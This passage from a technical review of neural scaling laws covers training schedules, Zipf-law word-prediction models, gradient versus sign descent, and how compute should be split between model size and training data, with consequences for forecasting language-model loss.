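Increasing the batch size can replace lowering the learning rate. For β above 1 - 1/α, the best schedule for increasing the batch size makes the loss fall as T^(-β), where T is the number of steps, so training finishes sooner if the hardware can process large batches in parallel. The number of examples needed to reach a given loss scales as before.

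### Label noise and the gain from momentum

Statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee a better exponent than αβ/(1+αβ) from noisy examples. When β is above 1 - 1/α, well-scheduled SGD achieves this exponent, so neither momentum nor preconditioning can improve it.

This limits the results for DANA, which Ferbach and colleagues derived for noiseless labels. In the worked example, DANA's time exponent of 0.48 can hold only until label noise starts to matter. After that, the best possible exponent is 0.33, which SGD can reach with the right learning-rate schedule.

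Below the line, Bordelon and Mori numerically optimized the momentum and learning-rate schedules together and found better exponents than SGD can reach, for instance at α = 2.8 and αβ = 0.3. They have no formula for the improved exponent. Above the line, the same search did not improve the exponent, as the limit requires.

### Loss curves that collapse

If these models describe real training, they should predict the shape of the whole loss curve as well as its end point. Take the two-term law for a hard task and train each model for a time T proportional to N^α, the compute-optimal rule for SGD. Divide the time by T and the reducible loss by its final value. With x = t/T, the curve becomes

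(x^(-β) + r) / (1 + r)

where r is the ratio of the floor to the time term at the end of training. Under the compute-optimal rule r is the same for every N, so the curves of all models coincide. If T grows at another rate, r changes with N and the curves separate.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, observed such a collapse in real networks, including transformers trained to predict the next token. With a decaying learning rate, the normalized curves of different models differed less than a single model's curves do between random seeds. The collapse failed when hyperparameters such as the learning rate did not scale well with model size, so it can be used to check a scaling study. They explain the collapse by the power-law form of the loss and a simple model of SGD noise, which also predicted loss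 curves under various schedules.

The collapse is good evidence for the power-law form, but we can infer little from it about where the exponents come from. Any two power laws balanced in a fixed proportion would produce the same collapse, whatever the underlying spectrum.

### What language-model training has confirmed

The evidence is strongest for learning-rate schedules. Li and colleagues trained two Llama-type language models, with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens. They fitted their formula to the loss curve from a schedule that cuts the learning rate at 80 and 90 percent of the run, and the fitted formula accurately predicted the curves for two other schedules. They also used a fitted formula to design a schedule for a 1-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network is active for each token. This schedule kept the learning rate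 constant for a long phase, then decayed it to far below a tenth of its peak, and gave a lower final loss than the three standard schedules they tried.

These tests confirm the form of the law and the benefit of decay, but not that decay changes the exponent. Testing that would require comparing the best constant rate with the best schedule at many run lengths.

Bordelon and Mori tested how the best peak learning rate depends on the length of the run. For an image network trained with SGD, the best peak rate stayed about the same as runs got longer when the schedule included decay, as the theory predicts for β below 1 - 1/α. For a GPT-2-style transformer with 125 million parameters, it fell in longer runs even with decay, which fits β above 1 - 1/α. The transformer result is weaker evidence because the model was trained with Adam, which the theory doesn't cover.

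The exponent gain from momentum has been tested on real text only once. Ferbach and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs, an older type of language network, and let η_2 fall as t^(-κ). Training diverged for κ below 0.6, and the compute exponent was better than SGD's for κ between 0.6 and 0.9 and equal to it from 1.0 upward, much as in the random-feature model. They compared only against SGD, but language models are normally trained with adaptive methods such as Adam. They leave combining DANA with Adam to future work.

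Preconditioning has saved compute in language-model training but has produced no lasting gain in the exponent. Ramani and Jain cite Zixi Chen and colleagues, who found that AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as Muon and similar optimizers. They also cite Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, who saw the advantage shrink from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, whereas a better exponent would make it grow with scale. Ramani and Jain suggest that larger networks may even out the spectrum themselves through feature learning, though differences in how well each group tuned AdamW could also explain part of the conflict between their results.

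How much any of these methods could help on text depends on α, and indirect estimates of α differ. Ramani and Jain assume a value of about 2, based on word frequencies. The LSTMs did best at κ = 0.7, which corresponds to α of about 1.4. If the transformer result means that β is above 1 - 1/α, then αβ is larger than α - 1. Kaplan and colleagues measured a model-size exponent below 0.1, and if that exponent is αβ, α must be below 1.1. Without label noise, decaying DANA would multiply the time exponent by 1.5 if α is 2, by 1.3 if α is 1.4, and by less than 1.1 if α is below 1.1.

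## Word-prediction models built on Zipf's law

The regression models assume a power-law spectrum, and for text, counting words gives one. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about ten times as often as the hundredth. The law is named after George Kingsley Zipf, a linguist who described it in the 1930s, though *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it to a 1916 publication by Estoup.

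Zipf's law is the case α = 1 of the power law p_k ~ k^(-α), where p_k is the frequency of the k-th most common word in a vocabulary of d words. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) fitted exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 to two collections of English text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) points out that real text does not follow a single exponent over the full range of frequencies, so these values are averages.

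Most of the earlier results need α above 1, and text falls just short of that. To see why it matters, suppose a model knows everything about the K most frequent words and nothing about the rest. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the share of the text it has not learned is

| Words learned, K | α = 0.94 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 74% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 54% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 34% | 0.06% |
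| 10,000 | 19% | 14% | 0.005% |

With α = 2, learning ten times as many words divides the unlearned share by about ten, which is a power law. With α = 1, each tenfold increase instead lowers the unlearned share by about 20 percentage points. The share then falls linearly with the logarithm of K, the number of words learned, and its value at a given K depends on the size of the vocabulary.

### The bigram model as a regression

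A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, treat this as linear regression. Each word is coded as a list of d numbers, one per vocabulary word, with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The model is a d × d table of weights, trained to minimize squared error. The best entry for words i and j is the fraction of occurrences of i that are followed by j.

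Two different words have no features in common, so the words themselves are the eigenmodes, and the eigenvalue of word k is its frequency p_k. (Ramani and Jain's value of about 2 for language also came from word frequencies, but in this model the frequencies are the eigenvalues, which puts α near 1.)

Kunstner and Bach assume that the words following any given word, sorted by frequency, also obey a power law with exponent α. The most likely next word can depend on the given word. Every word then has the same squared coefficient, A, which is the sum of its squared next-word frequencies. The target therefore has the same structure as the random teacher of Bahri and colleagues, with β = 1 - 1/α. At α = 1, β is zero, so the usual law t^(-β) predicts no progress.

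### Why gradient descent slows as the vocabulary grows

With a learning rate of 1/p_1, the fraction of the initial reducible loss that remains after t steps of gradient descent is

r(t) = Σ p_k (1 - k^(-α))^(2t)

Rare words are slow to learn because their weights only receive a gradient when the word occurs. As in the earlier models, gradient descent has learned about t^(1/α) modes after t steps, so what remains is roughly the share of the text made up of rarer words. Kunstner and Bach derive three different laws from this sum. To bring the remaining fraction down to ε, gradient descent needs, up to constants,

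| Word frequencies | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| α above 1 | (1/ε)^(α/(α-1)) |
| α = 1 | d^(1-ε) |
| α below 1 | d^α log(1/ε) |

Only the first row is an ordinary scaling law, equivalent to a loss of t^(-(1-1/α)). In the other two rows, a fixed number of steps achieves less as the vocabulary grows. Zipf's law is the worst case for small ε, because the rarest words take very long to learn and together still make up much of the text.

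For α = 1 and 50,000 words, the sum gives just under 50 steps to halve the loss, but about 5,500 to reduce it to 10 percent of its starting value. With 500,000 words, reaching 10 percent takes about 42,000 steps. With α = 2, it takes about 15 steps for any large vocabulary. On real text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Kunstner and Bach found a loss curve close to the predicted one. The number of steps also grew with vocabulary size much as predicted.

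The same counting applies to data. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a learner that memorizes what it has seen. The k-th most common word first appears after about k^α examples, so the error after P examples falls as P^(-(1-1/α)) for α above 1. For the word frequencies of a real text file, where α is close to 1, Hutter found that a power law fits the learning curve reasonably well but not perfectly.

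### What sign descent changes

Sign descent is a simple stand-in for Adam. It moves every weight by the same amount η in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of the size of its gradient, so the weights for a rare word move as fast as those for a common one.

Once a weight reaches its target, it keeps jumping back and forth across it, with an error of about η/2. To bring the largest weight, of size w, to its target in T steps, η has to be about w/T. Each current word has d weights, most of which should be nearly zero, and their jumps add up to a squared error of d(η/2)², or about dw²/(4T²). The initial squared error is of order w², so the fraction left after T steps is about d/T², up to constants. Reaching a fraction ε therefore takes about √(d/ε) steps.

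Kunstner and Bach obtain this rate for every α above 1/2, using a simplified description of the jumps. For Zipf-distributed words, the dependence on vocabulary size falls from nearly d to √d. They estimate a speedup of about 100-fold for common vocabulary sizes, which looks optimistic. With 50,000 words, their formulas give roughly 250 steps to reach 10 percent, about 20 times fewer than gradient descent needs, and about 40 times fewer at 1 percent.

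When α is above 1 and the vocabulary is large, gradient descent becomes faster than sign descent, because its step count no longer depends on the vocabulary size d, while sign descent still needs √d steps. The advantage of sign descent therefore comes from the heavy tail of word frequencies. It also requires a learning rate chosen for the length of the run. The analysis uses gradients computed on the whole dataset.

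### The loss with fixed random embeddings

A full bigram table for 50,000 words has 2.5 billion entries. Enoch and Dohmatob study a smaller model, in which each word has a fixed embedding of N random numbers. Training adjusts only the N × d weights that turn an embedding into a prediction. This is a random-feature model of width N, with words as its modes.

They train the model to convergence on P word pairs and compare its loss with that of the full table fitted to the same pairs. If every word appears in the data and N is below d, the extra loss is approximately

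A κ(N) + (1 - A)(d - N)/P

where κ(N) is the quantity that gives the loss of Maloney and colleagues' model with unlimited data, now with the word frequencies p_k as the eigenvalues. The full table removes about A from the initial loss, so κ(N) is the fraction of the possible improvement that the narrow model misses. (Enoch and Dohmatob define their regret as such a fraction, but their printed formula leaves out the division by A.)

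Both losses are computed on the training pairs. The second term measures how much lower the full table's loss is because it fits accidents of the sample that a narrower model cannot. This difference shrinks as 1/P, so the term can be mistaken for a data-scaling law, but it does not describe how the loss on new text improves with more data.

The dependence on width again has three cases:

- For α above 1, the missed fraction falls as N^(-(α-1)), as it does for random-teacher targets.
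- For α = 1, it is about log(d/N) / log d when N is much smaller than d.
- For α below 1, it stays near 1 in the limit of a large vocabulary unless N grows in proportion to d.

Solving for κ with α = 1 and 50,000 words gives a missed fraction of 50 percent at N = 1,000 and 23 percent at N = 10,000. A table that stored only the N most frequent words would miss 34 and 14 percent, because random embeddings use some of their capacity on rare words. Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 removes 15 percent of the remaining loss, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 removes 39 percent, so no single exponent describes the curve.

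On WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) and OpenWebText2 (web pages), the measured losses closely followed the theoretical curves over a range of widths and vocabulary sizes. Enoch and Dohmatob also say that their theory recovers the form of the empirical neural scaling laws, but it does so only for α above 1, and both text collections have an α below 1.

### Replacing squared error with cross-entropy

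Language models normally train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, tested whether the advantage of sign descent depends on the loss or the architecture. They began with a one-layer transformer and simplified it in stages. They froze everything except the output layer, then removed the attention layer, which left a bigram model. Finally, they gave every word the same embedding, so the model could learn only the overall word frequencies. Sign descent kept its advantage at every stage.

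For the last of these models, with α = 1 and exact gradients, they prove that gradient descent needs almost d steps to reach a fixed small error if its learning rate does not depend on d. Sign descent needs only about (log d)² steps, up to a further logarithmic factor. The model gives each word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient for a score is the predicted probability minus the true one, which is tiny for a rare word, so gradient descent changes that score slowly. Sign descent changes every score by the same amount at each step, and no score has to move by more than about (log d)/2, so it needs far fewer steps.

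The slowdown with vocabulary size therefore persists when the loss changes, at least in a model with no context. The advantage of sign descent is less certain when training uses random batches. Yadav and colleagues' guarantee requires batches of more than d log d examples. In their simulations, sign descent ended with a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024 and a lower one at 32,768.

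### From word pairs to longer contexts

A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone, so it misses most grammar and all of the topic. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, measured how the exponents change as this information is restored. They built a bigram model from a large set of web pages, generated artificial text from it, and trained two-layer transformers on that text with cross-entropy. They then repeated the training on text generated by small transformers and on the real web pages. For each type of text, they fitted power laws with an adjustable floor.

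| Training text | Exponent in parameters | Exponent in data | Estimated loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 | 5.40 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 4.04 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 3.81 |
| Real web pages | 0.35 | 0.51 | 3.18 |

The difference between the first and last floors roughly measures what bigrams omit. With the longer context, the average probability of the correct next token is about nine times higher. The parameter exponent falls by almost two thirds as the text becomes more realistic, so a value measured on bigrams would badly overestimate the benefit of larger models. The data exponent stays near 0.5 throughout.

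The first row also conflicts with the theory for fixed embeddings, which predicts a logarithmic curve in N when α is close to 1. The mismatch could have several causes, since the transformers learned their embeddings and used a different loss. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power-law fits only with exponential ones, so it is unknown how well a logarithmic curve would have fit.

A power-law loss curve is not in itself evidence for Zipf's law. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on random walks over a randomly linked network of about 8,000 points, where neither the frequencies of the points nor the transitions between them follow a power law. The loss still fell roughly as a power law, with exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

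Theorists disagree about how much of the scaling exponent for real language comes from word frequencies. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives a scaling law for cross-entropy from Zipf's law under fairly broad assumptions. The derivation uses Heaps' law, which describes how the number of distinct words grows with the length of a text, and Hilberg's hypothesis, which describes how the text's entropy (its unpredictability) grows. By contrast, *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyzes artificial languages whose grammar rules have Zipf-like frequencies. It finds that these frequencies determine the exponent when the task is to classify sentences, but change only the level at which the loss settles when the task is to predict the next token.

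### An exponent predicted from text statistics

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, leave word frequencies aside and ask how far back in a text a model can usefully look. They measure two quantities. One is H_n, the uncertainty about the next token that remains when the previous n tokens are known. The other is the strength of the strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart. Both fall roughly as power laws:

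H_n - H_∞ ~ n^(-γ)

correlation at distance n ~ n^(-ω)

(They write β for ω, which here would clash with the source exponent.)

A sample of P tokens estimates each correlation with a random error of about 1/√P. A correlation at distance n stands out from this error only if n^(-ω) is larger than P^(-1/2), so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2ω)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that range, its loss is close to H_n at the edge of the range, which gives

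L(P) - H_∞ ~ P^(-γ/(2ω))

| | γ | ω | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and lowers the reducible loss by about 20 percent.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of this text, and the slopes of the loss curves were close to the predictions. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the measured exponents overlapped the predicted range when the fit used up to 10 of the first 12 points for TinyStories and all 8 points for WikiText. The losses for different context lengths also fell on nearly the same curve after rescaling by γ and ω, which is a more demanding test than matching a slope.

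The theory has no parameter fitted to the final learning curve, but it still requires trained networks. Direct counts cannot give H_n for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ from the losses of their best-trained models. Different architectures gave similar values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text. The error bars are wide enough that, within the stated range for WikiText, halving the reducible loss could take anywhere from about 65 to 390 times as much data.

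These exponents are also far below the 0.51 that Barkeshli and colleagues found for web text. The two studies used different text collections and different fitting methods. Cagnetta and colleagues compare their prediction with the slope of the total loss, without subtracting a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor nearly halved the fitted parameter exponent for one family of language models, so this choice could explain part of the gap.

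Most exactly solvable models probably don't satisfy the assumption of fast learning within the usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for kernel methods, shallow networks and models that count word sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows too quickly with context length. For one of their transformers, they checked contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss at each length approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell. At their largest datasets, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the same exponents would hold for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

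## How to split compute, in the models and in language models

When the compute budget C grows, a developer can build a larger model, train for longer, or do both. If the best model size grows as C^s, the best training time grows as C^(1-s), so the split exponent s describes how to divide the compute. At s = 1/2, model size and training time grow at the same rate. The table lists s for the solvable models, along with the compute exponent, which measures how fast the loss falls as C grows at the best split.

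| Model | Assumptions | Split exponent s | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained ridge regression | Random-teacher target, α above 1, compute taken as NP | 1/2 | (α-1)/2 |
| Lazy, hard task | α above 1, β below 1 | 1/(1+α) | αβ/(1+α) |
| Lazy, easy task | β between 1 and 2 - 1/α | (αβ-α+1)/(αβ+1) | αβ/(αβ+1) |
| Lazy, super-easy task | β above 2 - 1/α | 1/2 | 1 - 1/(2α) |
| Lazy, slow spectrum | α and β below 1 | 1/2 | αβ/2 |
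| Lazy, noisy labels | β between 1 - 1/α and 1, decaying learning rate | 1/(αβ+2) | αβ/(αβ+2) |
| Lazy, decaying DANA | α above 1, β below 1, no label noise | (2α-1)/(α²+2α-1) | αβ(2α-1)/(α²+2α-1) |
| Feature learning within a fixed span | α above 1, β below 1 | 2/(2+α(1+β)) | 2αβ/(2+α(1+β)) |
| Shallow network that finds new features | Feature strengths i^(-b), fixed learning rate | 1/(1+b) | (2b-1)/(1+b) |

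For α above 1, no model with fixed features has a split exponent above 1/2. Feature learning can raise the exponent, but it stays below 2/3 because α(1+β) is always above 1 and b above 1/2.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Language-model studies usually count training tokens, D, instead of steps. The two are proportional at a fixed batch size, and training takes about 6ND operations. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times as much compute, the model should then be 5.4 times as large and train on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly equal growth, with exponents of 0.49 and 0.51. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a critique of fitting methods, lists both pairs. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the two-term formula directly, they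 got 0.46 and 0.54, according to *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026).

At the time, developers trained most large language models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed several larger models.

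Most of the explanations for the gap concern how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments and counted parameters and compute. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of them. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed the gap to parameter counting. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding table, which stores a vector for every token. This table makes up a larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving it out makes the best size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. Tomer Porian and colleagues pointed to the compute used by the last layer, the warmup period at the start of training, and the tuning of the optimizer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from early training, before the models had converged, which favors large models and short runs. If these explanations are right, theory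 does not need to reproduce the exponent of 0.73, which none of the models above produces when α is above 1.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's measurements from a published figure and repeated the direct fit. The exponent for data rose from 0.28 to 0.37 (Liu and Gore, 2026, *Neural Scaling Universality*), but the replication supported the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

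The exponents are still uncertain. Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10^21 operations, and got split exponents of 0.56 to 0.57. Estimates from the Chinchilla runs alone therefore range from 0.46 to 0.57, depending on which runs researchers fitted and how they measured the fit's error.

### Fits from 2024 to 2026

The next table adds newer fits for text. Most come from the collection by Czech and colleagues, including those for DeepSeek, xLSTM (a recurrent alternative to the transformer), Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo. The last two columns show what the solvable models would need to reproduce each value. "None" means no α above 1 works.

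| Fit | Split exponent s | α if lazy and hard | α(1+β) with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | 0.73 | None | None |
| Hoffmann, 2022 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 1.04 to 1.17 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| DeepSeek, early dataset | 0.45 | 1.22 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek, later dataset | 0.52 | None | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek, OpenWebText2 | 0.58 | None | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 | 0.46 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| xLSTM study, transformer | 0.575 | None | 1.5 |
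| xLSTM study, xLSTM | 0.55 | None | 1.7 |
| OLMo, transformer | 0.46 | 1.18 | 2.4 |
| OLMo, hybrid with recurrent layers | 0.49 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.57 | None | 1.5 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.46 | 1.16 | 2.3 |

Since Kaplan, the split exponents found for text have clustered around 1/2, some above it and some below. Architecture, data and tuning all seem to affect the value. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) mentions another group that found exponents similar to the paper's own, but recovered the Chinchilla values by using the same learning rate in every run. Leaving out embeddings does not always lead to a Kaplan-like result. The fits in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) exclude embedding parameters throughout, yet the transformer's split exponent is only 0.46.

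The split exponent is hard to measure because the loss changes little near the best split. Suppose the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 in both N and D. Over a thousandfold range of compute, split exponents of 0.50 and 0.55 lead to model sizes that differ by a factor of 1.4. A model 1.4 times too large or too small has a reducible loss only 0.7 percent above the minimum. The loss is similarly flat in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), which fits a split exponent of 0.69 to models of molecules written as text. Training every model on 20 tokens per parameter still kept the loss within 1 percent of the fitted optimum across the range of compute.

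Fitting methods also add errors. The common parabola method approximates the loss at each compute budget as a parabola in log model size. If the exponents for N and D differ, this shifts every estimated minimum by the same factor, which doesn't change the split exponent. But the exponent will be wrong if the tested sizes drift away from the best size as the budget grows. Czech and colleagues estimate that the parabola method overstated the best number of tokens for Llama 3's final budget by about 60 percent, but this wasted only about 6.5 percent of the compute.

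Videau and colleagues question the two-term formula itself. If the terms for N and D simply add up, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is small or large. In the Farseer collection of 404 training runs, extra data mostly helped large models more. Their alternative raises the whole sum to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^p + B/D^q)^k + E

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. The fits to Farseer and to their own runs gave k between 0.31 and 0.45, and predicted the loss of larger runs better than the plain sum did. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1.

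In a solvable model, Maloney and colleagues found that the loss of fully trained ridge regression is approximately (1/N + 1/P)^(α-1), which has this form with p = q = 1 and k = α - 1. The distorted-features term in the random-feature model cannot explain the effect, because it makes extra training help large models less.

The recommended split depends on the formula fitted to the losses. For the Farseer runs, the loss measurements imply that the best number of tokens per parameter falls with compute C as about C^(-0.14), while the two-term fit implies that it rises slightly. At ten times the largest measured compute, the two recommended ratios differ by a factor of about ten. Videau and colleagues' own runs show a trend in the opposite direction, and they conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture.

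### Which explanations survive

Paquette and colleagues suggested that a universal law might explain equal growth, since s = 1/2 for every super-easy task. But the compute exponent for these tasks is above 1/2, so halving the reducible loss would take less than four times as much compute. For language models, Hoffmann's original exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, give a compute exponent of only 0.15. The fit by Czech and colleagues gives 0.20, and the fits with k give 0.07 to 0.10. Even at 0.20, halving the loss takes about 30 times as much compute. The same objection rules out easy tasks. The comparison is rough because the solvable models use squared error and language models use cross-entropy, but the gap is very wide.

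The lazy model for hard tasks can have a low enough compute exponent, but it gives equal growth only as α approaches 1. Bordelon and colleagues saw support for it in Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that training should get slightly more of the added compute. They also cited a larger asymmetry in the same direction for simple fully connected networks on images. But about half of the newer text fits lie on the other side of 1/2, where this model has no solution. If α is slightly below 1, as it is for word frequencies, the slow-spectrum case gives exactly 1/2.

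The model of feature learning within a fixed span can match every fit to text except Kaplan's. This is weak evidence for it, because it has two adjustable exponents and the split depends on only one combination of them. The shallow network that finds new features is easier to test, since b determines both the split and the compute exponent. Compute exponents of 0.15 to 0.20 imply a split exponent of 0.60 to 0.62, slightly higher than the values from the text fits.

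Liu and Gore propose an explanation that doesn't require a power law in the data. They argue that the loss falls as D^(-1/3) because of softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. They add a term that falls as 1/width, because the network stores more features than it has dimensions, and another that falls as 1/depth, because layers average out one another's errors. Since N grows as width² times depth, the loss for a given N is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion. Both terms then fall as N^(-1/3), matching the exponent for D, so the split exponent is 1/2 and the compute exponent is 1/6.

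These values are close to many of the measurements, so equal growth is not specific evidence for the spectral models. Liu and Gore expect new data to change mainly the constants, while the spectral models also allow the exponents to change. DeepSeek's three datasets gave split exponents from 0.45 to 0.58. The exponents fitted by Barkeshli and colleagues imply a split exponent of 0.36 for bigram text and 0.59 for real web pages. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) compares five ways of writing molecules as text and finds that the best number of tokens per parameter fell with compute for four of them and rose for the fifth. These differences favor the spectral view, but fitting errors could account for a good part of them. Liu and Gore, for instance, find that the Farseer runs are consistent with exactly equal growth.

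They are clearly right that the constants matter. In their formula, the best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio between the constants for data and size, so doubling the data constant raises it eightfold. Measured ratios vary widely between architectures:

- *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) describes a compute-optimal model with about 2.4 billion parameters and 7.1 billion tokens, or 3 tokens per parameter. Spiking networks pass signals as discrete pulses.
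- *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens at a larger budget, or 80 per parameter. These models produce text by refining it over several passes.

The exponents in the solvable models determine how this ratio changes with compute, but not its value.

### The spectrum that would help

The most useful measurement would be the NTK spectrum of an untrained transformer that predicts the next token of real text. It would have to include both how fast the eigenvalues decay and how the target is spread over the modes. Word frequencies are a poor substitute because a transformer's kernel also depends on the context.

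Even this spectrum might not be enough to answer the question. If α = 1.2 and β = 0.3, a lazy network has exponents of 0.36 for size and 0.30 for training time, which give a split exponent of 0.45. Feature learning leaves the size exponent at 0.36 but raises the time exponent to 0.46 and the split exponent to 0.56. The lazy size and time exponents are close to Hoffmann's original 0.34 and 0.28, and the feature-learning ones are almost the same as the 0.35 and 0.46 that Czech and colleagues found. The choice of fit therefore matters as much as the choice between lazy training and feature learning.

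Researchers could avoid some of this trouble by training the same transformers on the same text in both regimes, using the same fitting method, and checking whether the split exponent rises by the amount that α and β imply. The test would be easier with a steeper spectrum. For the animate-versus-inanimate image task, where α is about 2, the predicted split exponent is 0.33 in the lazy regime and 0.48 in the feature-learning regime. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the resulting best model sizes differ by a factor of almost three.

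### Why developers train off the optimum

The compute-optimal split minimizes the cost of training, but developers also pay each time someone uses the model. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers often train a smaller model on far more text than is compute-optimal. Czech and colleagues say this is typical for small and medium-sized production models, while developers still often train their largest models close to the optimum.

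Because the optimum is flat, training a somewhat smaller model on more text takes little extra compute. With both exponents at 1/3, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 2.5 times as much text, which takes 23 percent more training compute. Each token takes about 6 operations per parameter in training and 2 in use, so the smaller model needs less compute overall once it has processed about 1.4 times as many tokens in use as the larger one saw in training. But a model one eighth of the optimal size could never reach that loss, however long it trained. None of the solvable models includes this tradeoff, because C = Nt covers only training.

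Developers can also run short of text, which leaves only larger models or repeated passes over the same data as uses for extra compute. Bordelon and colleagues include a data limit in their model, but their rule for splitting compute assumes plentiful data. When they trained transformers on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, wider networks always did better before the data repeated. With only 5 million tokens, wider networks could overfit. Liu and Gore argue that the main limit is the number of training steps rather than the amount of data, so reusing a large and varied dataset may continue to lower the loss.

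In sparse architectures, such as mixture-of-experts models, adding parameters need not increase the compute used per step, so C = Nt no longer holds. The best split can also change. Among the multimodal models that Czech and colleagues list, which handle images as well as text, the split exponent is 0.53 for a dense design and 0.36 for a sparse one. The solvable models in the comparison are all dense, so they cannot explain this difference.

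## What the models imply for forecasting capabilities

To forecast capabilities from scaling laws, a forecaster first predicts the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute, and then predicts what a model with that loss will be able to do. The solvable models apply directly only to the first prediction, because they describe the average error over a whole task and contain nothing that corresponds to passing an exam or writing a working program.

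### From compute to loss

The solvable models give a reason to expect a power law to continue, which a straight line on a log-log plot alone does not. In these models, the loss keeps following the same power law as long as the modes still to be learned continue the spectral pattern of the earlier ones and the bottleneck stays the same.

Past losses cannot confirm the condition on the spectrum. In the worked example with α = 1.25 and β = 0.4, the best model size grows as C^0.44, so 1,000 times as much compute lets a model learn about 22 times as many modes. The existing measurements would then cover less than 5 percent of the modes the forecast depends on. The exponent can also change if the bottleneck does, for example when a developer runs out of fresh text.

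The models also suggest that a forecast extrapolating the current slope is likely to underestimate the loss. On a log-log plot, a sum of power laws always curves toward a shallower slope because the slowest term eventually dominates. This holds even if the forecaster picks the best model size for every compute budget. Suppose that 90 percent of the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(-0.3) and the rest as C^(-0.1). The current slope is then 0.28. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the reducible loss is 13 percent higher than that slope predicts, and after a millionfold increase it is 88 percent higher. The loss exponent that Paquette and colleagues measured in their toy models also drifted toward a shallower slope.

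Other effects work in the opposite direction. Feature learning makes the loss on hard tasks fall faster once the features start to change, and if the number of latent features is finite, the loss eventually falls below the power law. A forecaster can't correct for the effects in either direction without knowing which are stronger.

### How errors grow with distance

If the exponent is wrong by ε, a forecast over a C-fold increase in compute misstates the reducible loss by a factor of C^ε.

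| Error in the exponent | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.26 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Fits to the Chinchilla runs put the compute exponent at 0.15 to 0.20. If a forecaster assumes 0.20 and the true value is 0.15, the reducible loss after a 1,000-fold increase in compute will be about 1.4 times the forecast, and reaching the forecast loss will take a 10,000-fold increase.

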